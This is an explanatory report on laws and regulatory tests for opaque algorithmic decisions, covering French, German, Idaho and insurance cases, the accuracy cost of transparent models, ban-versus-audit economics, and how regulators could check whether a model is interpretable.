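A 1978 law barred French public services from making decisions about people entirely by computer. By 2018 the government wanted to relax the ban. It argued that human involvement added little to mass decisions such as calculating income tax, according to the Défenseur des droits' *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). A new law let authorities base a decision solely on an algorithm if they told the person about it, allowed an appeal and didn't use sensitive data, such as health records.

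A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council. They argued that a self-learning algorithm could change the rules it applied, so the authority wouldn't know which rules had decided a case and couldn't publish them in advance.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but set limits. An authority may automate a decision only by applying rules and criteria it has defined in advance. It must also control the algorithm well enough to give the person affected a detailed, understandable explanation of how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm can't be the sole basis for a decision if it can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

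Suppose a French office used boosted trees to award housing grants. If the software retrained itself every night and used the new trees immediately, the ruling would forbid it. If the office froze the trees and validated each new version before using it, the ban on self-revision wouldn't apply, even though the frozen trees would be no easier to understand.

The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. A strict court might hold that no one can explain 500 trees in detail, or that an office hasn't defined its rules in advance if a machine learning program found them. Either ruling would exclude most opaque models from fully automated decisions. But the Council singled out algorithms that revise themselves, which would be odd if the duty to explain already excluded most opaque models, so a narrower reading seems more likely. Authorities avoid the problem if people write every instruction, as they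 did for Parcoursup, the French university admissions system.

The ruling is clearer about secrecy. If an authority can't disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it can't base a decision solely on that algorithm. An Austrian credit agency can ask a judge to weigh its trade secrets against a customer's rights, but a French authority in the same position has to involve a human in the decision.

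These limits are hard to enforce if people can't find out how an authority made its decision. *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 test in which researchers requested information about 14 algorithms, ranging from one in a metro turnstile to one that estimates the risk of tax fraud. Only six requests received a substantive reply, and five of those were refusals. Only the public employment service, Pôle emploi, disclosed anything, and it released the source code of a program that prioritises jobseekers' emails.

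The researchers also found only two relevant court judgments on access to source code between June 2022 and August 2024. The test suggests that someone refused a housing grant would struggle to learn whether the office had broken the 2018 rule. It doesn't show how often authorities break that rule, because it included private organisations as well as public ones.

### Germany: voters must be able to check

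In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in electronic memory and could print the totals. The interior ministry refused to release the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that using these machines had been unconstitutional because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court reasoned that elections give parliament its authority, so voters must be able to see for themselves that the count is right. It also worried that a single software fault can affect every machine that runs the program, whereas tampering with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and risks discovery.

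The court found that official testing and security seals couldn't make up for this. Disclosure might be enough to make a tool like COMPAS transparent, but it wouldn't have made the Nedap machines lawful. Even if the source code were published, only specialists could evaluate it, and they would do so long before election day. A simpler program wouldn't have helped either, because even if the counting software were ten lines long, a voter couldn't tell whether the machine in front of her was running those ten lines.

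But the court would allow a machine that printed a paper record for the voter to check before casting her vote, or one that scanned a ballot she had marked herself, however complicated the software in either. So the judgment excludes machines that keep only an electronic record, but doesn't require software that people can read.

Germany gave up little by excluding the machines. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009), only 39 voting districts had used them, and the court noted that earlier elections had produced preliminary results within hours without them. The court didn't order a new election, because there was no sign that the machines had miscounted or that anyone had manipulated them. According to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*, the Dutch government, by contrast, responded to a demonstrated weakness, imposing a moratorium after hackers tampered with similar machines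 in 2006.

### Software independence in American voting

The voluntary federal guidelines for US voting systems include a similar idea as a technical requirement called software independence, which means that an undetected change or error in the software must not be able to cause an undetectable change in the result. The Election Assistance Commission (2025), the federal agency that certifies voting systems, says manufacturers typically meet this requirement with paper-based systems that officials can audit.

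Suppose 1,000 people vote, and the true result is 520 to 480. A software fault moves 30 votes to the loser, so the machine reports 490 to 510. If the votes exist only in the machine's memory, a recount will produce the same totals. Paper ballots that voters have checked and cast can reveal the fault and provide the correct result, but only if someone counts them by hand.

Software independence is an outcome standard, since manufacturers can use any software as long as officials can check its result. It works for elections because voters' marks provide a record of the right answer outside the machine. It wouldn't work for Ana's lender, which has no such record to check its refusals against.

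### Idaho: opening risk scores to inspection

Courts in Idaho use risk scores to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Under a 2019 state law, the tools that produce these scores "shall be transparent". According to PocketLaw's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* page, all records used to build or validate a tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If the court considers a defendant's score, any party to the case can review all the calculations and data behind it.

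The campaign group EPIC explains in *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) that the law also prevents developers from withholding this information as a trade secret. EPIC calls Idaho the first state with a law specifically promoting transparency in pre-trial risk assessment tools. The bill as introduced (Idaho Legislature, 2019) would also have banned any tool until someone had shown that it was free of bias, but the enacted section opens with the transparency requirement instead.

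The specific duties address secrecy but do little about complexity. A county that scored defendants with a neural network could disclose every weight and calculation, and a defendant still wouldn't know why he had scored a 6 instead of a 3. His lawyer could argue that the tool isn't "transparent", since the law requires transparency in addition to the disclosure duties. A court might agree, or it might decide that the duties spell out what "transparent" means. The glass-box law that Garrett and Rudin propose would settle the question by requiring a model people can follow.

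From January 2025, the Idaho Supreme Court's *In re* (2024) allows courts to consider only approved tools. It endorses the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment, two short, simple checklists that add up points. The court endorsed them because researchers had validated them nationally and found them effective, and it didn't mention that people could read them.

An Austrian case shows how much disclosure can achieve when a model is simple. In 2019 the national employment agency developed a regression-based score for jobseekers' chances of finding work. When the details became public, people could see that the formula took points off for being a woman, having a disability or being over 30. It also penalised mothers but not fathers. The data protection authority declared the system illegal, and although that decision was overturned on appeal, the Défenseur des droits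 reports that the agency no longer uses it.

### Insurance: formulas that regulators review

American home and car insurers generally have to file their pricing plans with state regulators, who check, among other things, that prices aren't unfairly discriminatory. Insurers have traditionally used generalised linear models, or GLMs, for this. A typical pricing GLM has the form

ln(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

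where each x describes the customer and each β is a weight fitted to past claims. Because the formula adds logarithms, each characteristic multiplies the price by a fixed factor. Suppose the base price is $800, and the factors are 1.25 for a driver under 25, 1.10 for living in a city and 0.90 for having made no claims. The driver pays 800 × 1.25 × 1.10 × 0.90 = $990. Moving to the country would save her $90. A regulator can ask the insurer to justify the 1.10 and compare it with the claims data. Boosted trees would give the regulator no such figure to question.

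This made GLMs the safer choice for insurers, even without a law requiring them. *Random Forest Models* (Kloese, 2021), written by an actuary at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which supports the state regulators, called GLMs the industry standard. But some insurers were already filing additive models, tree-based models and neural networks. They mostly used the neural networks to turn images into scores. If an insurer feeds such a score into a GLM, the regulator can read the GLM's formula but can't see how the network produced the score.

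S&P Global's *Machine learning methods getting approval in P&C rate filings* (2022) reviewed filings from 2019 to 2021 and found that a few insurers had won approval for machine learning methods. It noted that regulators wanted a model to be explainable before they approved it.

Regulators have since developed questions for the newer models. NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) lists the information a state may need to review boosted trees or random forests, which combine the predictions of many separate trees. An insurer doesn't have to supply every item for every filing. The NAIC added guidance on additive models in 2023 (NAIC, 2024). Its staff also examine models for states that ask, but the NAIC (2025) says they don't recommend accepting or rejecting a model, so each state still decides for itself.

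Before the association wrote its guidance on trees, *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking*, from NAMIC, a trade group for mutual insurers, objected to a draft of the general guidance. The draft told regulators to require an intuitive or causal reason for every factor that affects a price, and the paper argued that the law contained no such requirement. This requirement would be separate from readability, since a GLM can show exactly how much more a group of drivers pays without anyone knowing why they have more accidents.

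### When governments restrict opaque systems

In each of these cases, the state either used the system itself or reviewed the prices it produced. The system also had a narrow task that a simpler method could already do. German officials could count paper ballots, French authorities could apply written rules, Idaho's courts had checklists, and insurers had generalized linear models. A government gives up less by excluding an opaque system when a workable replacement already exists.

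State involvement alone doesn't lead to a ban. The French ruling lets an authority use an opaque model to flag possible tax fraud if an official then investigates and decides. Written rules can calculate a tax bill, but they are worse at finding people who hide income, so the authority would lose more by excluding machine learning from fraud detection.

Restrictions can also apply to private decisions that involve no filed price. In 2022 the CFPB told private lenders not to use models that prevented them from giving accurate reasons for refusing credit. The GDPR's right to an explanation binds private companies too. Both cases still involve a narrow task with a simpler alternative, the credit scorecard. These features therefore seem to matter more than whether the decision-maker is a public body.

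A simpler alternative may not remain the norm for long, however. Insurance regulators had GLMs that worked and the power to question anything else, but they still began to approve tree-based models. A legislature that wanted lenders to keep using scorecards would probably have to require them by statute, because regulators who can approve any model that satisfies them may come to accept more complicated ones.

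## How much accuracy would a mandate cost, and when is the cost justified?

Governments have mostly excluded opaque systems from tasks that a simpler method could already do. If a lender or hospital had to replace its opaque model with a transparent one, how many more mistakes the replacement made would depend on whether it worked with records, such as credit files, or images, such as scans.

### Three rules against COMPAS

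The best-known comparison involves COMPAS, a tool with a secret formula that scores defendants from 1 to 10. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared it with CORELS rule lists, such as the three-rule list based on age, sex and prior offences. The researchers split the Florida court data into ten parts, learned a list from nine of them and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until each part had been the test. They counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years.

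The rule lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. Both figures varied by almost two percentage points across parts of the data, so the two methods were effectively tied. Both were wrong for about a third of defendants, and both wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones.

The test favoured the rule lists in two ways. CORELS learned them from data on defendants in the same county, whereas COMPAS is a commercial product for courts in many places. The researchers also reduced COMPAS's ten-point score to a yes or no, which discards some of the information in the score. Still, if COMPAS's 130-odd factors helped much in predicting reoffending beyond age and prior offences, it should have beaten the rule lists instead of tying with them.

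On the same data, making predictions fairer seems to reduce accuracy more than making them readable does. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) gives examples of rule lists that also had to meet various tests of equal treatment between groups, and their accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.5%.

### Why noisy outcomes leave room for simple models

Suppose Ana's lender tests a scorecard and boosted trees on 1,000 past borrowers, and the two models disagree about 40 of them. These are borderline cases, and even a perfect model couldn't be sure which of them would repay. Say the trees always pick the likelier outcome for these 40 people, and that outcome happens 60% of the time. The trees will be right about 24 of them and the scorecard about 16, so the trees gain 8 correct answers in 1,000, or 0.8 percentage points. In general, the gain is

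d × (2p − 1),

where d is the share of cases on which the models disagree and p is the chance of the likelier outcome. If each borderline case is a coin flip (p = 0.5), the gain is zero. If the outcome is certain (p = 1), it is the full 4 points.

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but about equally good models the Rashomon effect. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) measure it with the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of all models of a given type, such as trees up to a certain size, that have an error close to the lowest. They report that this ratio is often large for data on lending, healthcare and criminal justice, and they attribute this to noise.

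Their explanation depends partly on how analysts work. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. A very flexible model then does worse on new cases because it has fitted the random quirks of its own sample. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler type of model, and a larger fraction of the models of that type perform nearly as well as the best one.

Some of the good models are probably simpler still, for a geometric reason. Each model can be pictured as a curve. If a wiggly curve predicts well, and so does every curve within a certain distance of it, then a smoother curve through the middle of the wiggles may also lie within that distance and so predict well. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this must happen. It also reports that in all 52 data sets the researchers examined, accuracy rose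 at first and then levelled off as they allowed more complex models.

The argument shows that a good simple model is likely to exist, but someone still has to find it. Breiman thought that accuracy generally required complexity. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman based his view of simple models on linear models and on decision trees that 1980s software built with rules of thumb. Current programs can find small, accurate trees within minutes.

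Rudin's example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from records dating back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Power engineers could also understand the regression, and their comments helped the team fix the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

The argument depends on outcomes being noisy, and Rudin accepts that it may apply less to images and language, which have little noise. When two models disagree about what a photograph shows, one of them is usually wrong.

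A model's outputs also have no noise, since it always gives the same application the same score. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that a simple approximation of an already chosen opaque model will generally lose accuracy, even when a simple model fitted to the real outcomes would not. So to measure the accuracy lost to transparency, a regulator should compare a scorecard's predictions with whether borrowers actually defaulted. A scorecard that disagrees with the boosted trees about many applicants may still predict defaults just as well.

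### Additive models in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks on spreadsheet-like data are less favourable to transparent models than the COMPAS result. One is TabArena, a public leaderboard that tests methods on 51 data sets. Its main transparent entry is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model with terms for some pairs of inputs. LightGBM and CatBoost are popular programs for building boosted trees.

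In *TabArena* (2025), which introduced the leaderboard, tuned LightGBM was clearly ahead of tuned EBM. Always picking the best method for each data set would have made the error 14.4% lower than EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's.

Since then, pretrained tabular models have overtaken both. These are large neural networks trained on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A lender would give the model a table of past borrowers with known outcomes and a new applicant's details, and it would make a prediction without further training, though nobody can follow how it does this.

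*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, autumn 2026) lists the full standings of 99 entries. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess does, so a method with a 400-point lead should win about ten times out of eleven. The last column gives the average percentage by which the best method for each data set would cut the error.

| Model | Type | Elo | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Transparent if short | 988 | 33.8% |
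| EBM | Additive | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Mitra-v2 | Pretrained | 1,761 | 8.4% |

These ratings imply that LightGBM would beat EBM on about 71% of data sets, and that Mitra-v2 would beat EBM on about 95%. Mitra-v2 isn't the leader. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1,904 for its own pretrained model, which ranked fourth. Boosted trees have fallen far behind. CatBoost was the best method on almost none of the data sets in the results reported in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

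A model can beat another often but only by a small margin. For yes-or-no outcomes such as default, a common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose EBM scores 0.80 on a lender's data, 0.20 short of a perfect 1. Based on the averages in the table, LightGBM's shortfall would be about 4% smaller and Mitra-v2's about 13% smaller, giving them scores of roughly 0.81 and 0.83.

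The gap also depends on the task. LightGBM leads EBM by 365 points on the 13 data sets where the answer is a quantity, such as a price, but by 156 across all 51, so the gap on yes-or-no outcomes must be narrower. Additive models do worst where three or more inputs act together, because they have no terms for such interactions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) makes this point but still describes them as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small data sets. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed published comparisons in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* and similarly judged the loss of accuracy modest in many applications.

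In a 2025 essay, Rudin says that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems because they can't. That claim now looks too strong for spreadsheet data in general. It may still be true of predicting credit risk or reoffending, since the leaderboard mixes noisy tasks with ones where a good model can be almost perfect.

Transparent models have improved too. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new additive model on 300 data sets. Without tuning for individual data sets, it came 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories.

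They also tested the models on cases unlike the ones used for training. They cut a region out of each data set, trained the models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 data sets with usable results. The median advantage was about 0.12 in R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. This would help a lender that starts to attract a new kind of applicant. But the tests left the relationship between inputs and outcomes unchanged, and a recession would change it.

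This model includes a term for every pair of inputs, so 20 inputs produce 190 surfaces to inspect. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even standard EBMs learn surfaces too irregular to interpret or check against existing knowledge. Koike's alternative allows only one smooth shape for each pair. On six benchmarks, it roughly matched additive models without pair terms and came close to those with them. How much accuracy a mandate would sacrifice therefore depends on how easy to read a model must be, and the additive models with the best scores may be the hardest to read.

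### Images and signals

Since images contain little noise, we have no general reason to expect a transparent model to match an opaque one's accuracy on them. Until recently, concept bottleneck models were often less accurate. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains that the network loses any useful information that its named concepts don't cover.

Some developers recovered the accuracy by adding a side channel, a few unnamed numbers that bypass the concepts. An arthritis model might then output "bone spurs" and "narrowed joint space" but base part of its grade on something it doesn't show. The paper's remedy is to train the concept model to imitate an opaque network, without a side channel.

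*AnyBottle* (2026) also uses an opaque network as a teacher, and its results suggest that the gap can be small. The concept model matched its teacher on most of six image sets and beat it on one set of flowers. On a set of dogs and on ISIC-7, a set of skin images, it came within two percentage points, which means up to 200 more mistakes in every 10,000 images. The skin result is the most relevant to medicine but the least reassuring, because the teacher did poorly there.

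Networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, or prototypes, can be much more or much less accurate than ordinary ones. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) compared three networks on an artificial task using images with several layers, or channels. The ordinary network was right 93.7% of the time, a standard prototype network 68.5%, and a network with separate prototypes for each channel 97.8%. The task suited the last design because the correct answer was made to depend on individual channels. Still, testing only the standard prototype network would have suggested that transparency lowers accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

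A regulator also can't judge from accuracy whether the prototypes make sense. *OPAL* (2026) tested prototype networks on bird photographs and measured consistency, which is whether a prototype picks out the same part of the bird across photographs. Removing two components from the paper's network reduced accuracy only slightly but made consistency much worse. A hospital could therefore buy a supposedly transparent scan reader that is highly accurate but gives nearly useless reasons.

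### Ban complex models, or audit them?

If complex models are more accurate, a regulator could allow and inspect them instead of requiring transparent ones. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) presents an economic model of this choice.

A lender wants the most accurate predictions it can get. The regulator also wants accuracy but cares about something else as well, such as equal treatment of different groups. The regulator can't take in the lender's full model, so it sees only a simple description, which says how the scores depend on a few chosen inputs on average. The regulator has two options:

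- Under a ban, the lender may use only a weighted sum of a few inputs. The regulator can understand this completely and set every weight.
- Under an audit, the lender may use any model, as long as the simple description matches the one the regulator wants. The regulator then controls the part of the model that the description covers, and the lender controls the rest.

Each option has its own cost to the regulator. A ban gives up the accuracy that a simple formula can't achieve. An audit leaves the lender free to pursue its own aims wherever the description doesn't reach. Audits are better if

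average of (f − f* − a)² < average of (f* − s)²,

where f is the score from the lender's preferred model and f* the score from the regulator's. On the left, a is the part of their disagreement that the audited inputs can capture, so the left side measures the disagreement that remains. On the right, s is the closest simple formula to the regulator's preferred model, so the right side measures what a ban loses.

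The invented losses below show how each side can win.

| Situation | Disagreement before the audit | Disagreement left after it | Loss from a simple model | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar aims, complicated task | 6 | 2 | 10 | Audit |
| Very different aims | 30 | 15 | 10 | Ban |
| Similar aims, simple task | 6 | 2 | 1 | Ban |

A ban on complex models is worse than an audit when the lender and the regulator want fairly similar things and complexity adds a lot of accuracy. It is better when their aims differ so much that the audit misses a large disagreement, or when a simple model is almost as good. Rudin believes that simple models are normally almost as good in credit and criminal justice, so someone who accepts the argument from noise can accept this economic model and still favour a ban.

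The choice of inputs to audit also matters. Suppose borrowers with a credit line secured on their home tend to repay in good times but default in a recession. The lender treats the credit line as a good sign because good times are more common. The regulator worries about recessions and wants it to count against the borrower. An audit of how the model treats credit lines would resolve this dispute, while an audit of how it treats past defaults would miss it, even if past defaults explain most of the model's scores. Blattner and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the inputs that best reveal the disagreement, whereas tools such as SHAP usually identify the inputs that matter most to the model overall.

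In their model, a ban is always the worse choice in one kind of case. Suppose a company develops a diagnostic tool using one group of patients, and a hospital treats a different mix. If they agree about each patient's risk, the most accurate model suits them both. A simple formula has to compromise between patients, and the best compromise for the company's patients may be a poor one for the hospital's. This result assumes the company has enough data to predict accurately for every kind of patient.

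### The test on credit files

Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. The complex model was a set of boosted trees that used 518 inputs to predict default within two years. The simple one was a weighted sum of five inputs. The first regulator they imagined wanted to reduce the gap in approval rates between minority applicants and everyone else.

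| Rule | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Five-input formula, lender's weights | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-input formula, regulator's weights | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Boosted trees, general audit | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, audit aimed at group differences | 0.0 | 0.1031 |

The aimed audit almost eliminated the gap and raised the error by 10%. The ban raised the error by 22%, even with the regulator choosing the weights, and left a gap of one point. On these figures, both the lender and the regulator would prefer the audit.

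The audit also gave the better result for a second regulator, who cared about how the model would perform in a recession. But the recession was hypothetical. The researchers took 50,000 people whose card applications had recently been rejected and assumed that all of them would default in bad times and none in good times.

The comparison exaggerates the accuracy lost to transparency, because the simple model had so few inputs. The researchers also fitted an ordinary linear formula to all 518 inputs, and its error was 0.0959, less than 3% higher than that of the boosted trees. In AUC terms, the trees ranked about 867 of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers correctly and the linear formula about 860. Most of the accuracy lost under the ban came from discarding 513 inputs.

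Even a commercial credit score, used alone, had an error of 0.1031, lower than the five-input formula's. Blattner and colleagues report that their findings hold with ten or twenty inputs, but they didn't test an additive model with curves or a well-made scorecard. Nobody could read a formula with 518 terms at a glance, but a lender could still find the reasons for a refusal by subtraction. On these data, a mandate that allowed such a formula would reduce accuracy only a little, whereas one that required a five-line card would reduce it a lot.

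The economic model also leaves out Ana's interest in knowing why the lender refused her. Its regulator cares about overall accuracy and group differences, and only the regulator receives the audit. An audited lender could treat every group equally and still send her false reasons. The economic model assumes that the regulator knows which scores it wants and sees a true description of the lender's model. The researchers who fooled LIME and SHAP showed that a dishonest company can make that description false.

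### Can explanations harm consumers?

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, studied a cost that has nothing to do with accuracy. They imagined two companies, such as lenders, that compete on price, quality and explanations. Apart from a fixed amount, a customer's benefit from choosing one of them is

θq − p − t(1 − ξ)d,

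where q is the quality of the service, θ is how much she values quality, and p is the price. The last term is her dissatisfaction with the explanation. It depends on the distance d between the kind of explanation she wants and the kind the company offers, and on how much she minds the difference, t. The regulator sets ξ, the level of explanation, anywhere from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

Full explanations satisfy everyone, because the last term becomes zero, but they can also remove the only difference between the companies. If the two offer the same quality but explain their decisions differently, each can charge slightly more to the customers who prefer its style. Once both have to explain everything, customers choose the cheaper one. The companies cut their prices until they can't recover what they spent on quality, and in some cases both leave the market and customers have no service.

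This result concerns full explanations and isn't evidence against mandates in general. If the regulator picks the right level of explanation, which may be less than full, a mandatory rule produces at least as much total welfare as an optional one. The mandate adds nothing if customers care little about explanations, because companies would then offer them anyway.

Mohammadi and colleagues assume that explanations are free and don't reduce accuracy, and they cite Rudin to justify the second assumption. Blattner and colleagues' case for audits depends on the opposite assumption, that simple models are substantially worse. The two papers therefore can't be combined into a single economic case against transparency.

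The more serious problem is that every customer in the two-company model gets the service, so no one is in Ana's position. Explanations in the model make customers more satisfied, but no one uses them to correct a mistaken record or prove discrimination. We might learn something from it about a rule requiring lenders to explain their interest rates to borrowers, but it gives lawmakers little reason to oppose a duty to explain refusals.

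### How large a loss to accept

Rudin's proposed rule would forbid an opaque model only if someone could build an equally accurate transparent one. If "equally" means exactly, a lender could avoid the rule by showing that its opaque model's AUC is 0.001 higher. Judging by the 2026 leaderboard, a pretrained model would usually provide such a gain, so the rule might now restrict hardly anyone, even though it looked strict when boosted trees were the main opaque alternative. A legislature that wants the rule to have an effect has to specify how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

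For credit, a loss of one point of AUC seems acceptable. Much of the harm falls on the lender, through extra defaults, and some falls on applicants who are mistakenly refused. But every refused applicant can get the true reasons and find errors in her file. Correcting those errors also recovers some accuracy, as it did with New York's manholes. A loss of three or more points is harder to defend, because many more people would be wrongly refused, or would get loans they couldn't repay, so that others could have better explanations.

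For parole and bail, the COMPAS comparison found no loss of accuracy, so courts have no accuracy-based reason to prefer an opaque tool unless its seller can show that it is more accurate on local cases. Medical scans are different because the patient who would get the explanation would also be harmed by any extra mistakes, and a hospital can often check the result later. Most patients would presumably prefer the more accurate reading. A mandate for scan-reading AI would make sense only where a transparent design had matched the opaque one on that task, in a test on the kind of patients whose scans it will read.

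A lender can't work out what it would lose from averages over 51 data sets, so it would have to compare the two kinds of model on its own records. Even then, it could test them only on people it had approved. Blattner and colleagues' main sample has the same limitation, since everyone in it had opened a card. The opaque model might be much better or much worse at judging people lenders turn away. A lender could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and checking which model better predicted their repayments.

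## Could a regulator tell whether a model complies?

Suppose a legislature accepts a small loss of accuracy in lending and passes a narrow law that bars lenders from using opaque models to decide loans. An examiner enforcing it at Ana's lender has to work out what counts as opaque, inspect the lender's model, confirm that it is the one scoring applicants, and find out whether the lender changes it after the inspection.

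### What counts as transparent?

Ana's three-line scorecard is easy to judge, but a list of 4,000 if-then rules is harder. Each rule is in plain English, but rule 3,000 applies only to people whom the first 2,999 rules missed, so nobody can tell from reading that rule alone which applicants it affects.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take in the whole model and work through every step in a reasonable time. It calls a model "decomposable" if each input, weight and calculation makes sense on its own. A long rule list can be decomposable but not simulatable. Lipton adds that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

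A cap on size is the easiest test to apply. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) suggests that an ordinary person can understand a regression with at most two variables, or a tree two questions deep. A cap that low would outlaw Ana's scorecard, which has three inputs. A cap of 15 inputs would allow most scorecards, but a lender could get around it by using an opaque model to combine 300 facts into one "risk index" and listing that index as a single input.

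The law could instead list approved types of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) sorts models partly by Lipton's categories and limits the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. A list without such limits would be easy to evade. A lender could train boosted trees, grow one enormous decision tree that copies their predictions, and register that tree as an approved model.

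A third option is to test whether people can predict what the model will do. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to work out a model's yes-or-no output by hand, then to say what it would be after a small change to the input. They analyzed answers from 930 people. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

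| Model | Correct output | Correct output after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Small neural network | 60% | 54% |

People did better than chance on the neural network's original output because a worksheet led them through the arithmetic, which they could follow without understanding the model. When the input changed, they did no better than chance. Asking about changed inputs is therefore the better test, and it is closer to what Ana wants to know.

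A lender could still pass by choosing easy cases or coaching the people who take the test. The result also depends on how much of the model those people see on the screen. In the apartment-pricing experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who saw all eight weights of a formula were worse at guessing its predictions than people who saw none. A formula might therefore fail when tested on members of the public, even if an examiner with a spreadsheet could follow it easily.

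*Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (Vonderhaar and Couder, 2026) treats interpretability as impossible to measure directly, and proposes checking whether developers have saved specified records about the model and its data. But a lender could pass this check with a model that nobody understands.

For lending, the best definition would probably combine several tests. The law could list approved model types with a size limit for each, require every input to have a plain meaning, and let the examiner choose the "what if" questions. The size limits would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are.

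### Concepts that carry hidden information

Even a model with plainly named parts can use information that the names don't reveal. The best-studied example is the concept bottleneck, which *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested on knee X-rays. Its concepts "leak" if the scores for features such as "bone spurs" carry other information that helps with the prediction.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", and a second network to tell from those scores whether the digit was odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the images, so the true answer to both questions was always no. The second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

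The second network could work out which digit an image showed because the scores were probabilities. An image that looks slightly like a 4 might score 0.08, and one that looks nothing like a 4 might score 0.01. A person would read both as "not a 4", but the network used the difference to identify the digit.

The same problem occurs with medical images. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 36,369 knee X-rays in which each network could use only one concept. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of that concept gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Networks that learned the concept and the grade together had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. These errors are lower than the concept alone allows, so the networks must have been using something else in the image.

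*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment based on concepts from a biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. The model's score for the tumour's grade might also contain information about the spread. A doctor who corrected the grade would then unknowingly change what the model had inferred about the spread.

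Researchers have proposed several ways to detect leakage, but some are easy to pass:

- *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best that anyone could achieve with the true concepts. This can miss leakage when the concepts are good. With all ten X-ray concepts, the true values gave an error of 0.16 and the jointly trained network 0.42, so that network would pass even if it leaked.
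- Parisini and colleagues measure how much more each predicted concept reveals about the outcome than its true value does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied this measure to four designs. One scored 0.002, against 0.05 to 0.11 for the others, because it ignored its concepts and made its prediction straight from the image.
- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that they carry no information. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but one that learns concepts without human labels leaked strongly.

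The shuffling test looks the most useful for a regulator. It should also detect a design that doesn't use its concepts, since that design would stay accurate after the shuffling. But running the test would require access to the training data and code.

A regulator could also try to prevent leakage. By Parisini and colleagues' definition, a model doesn't leak if it learns its concepts separately from the outcome and passes on only yes-or-no answers. A regulator could easily write these conditions into a list of approved designs, but would also need to limit the number of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal more about an image than expected.

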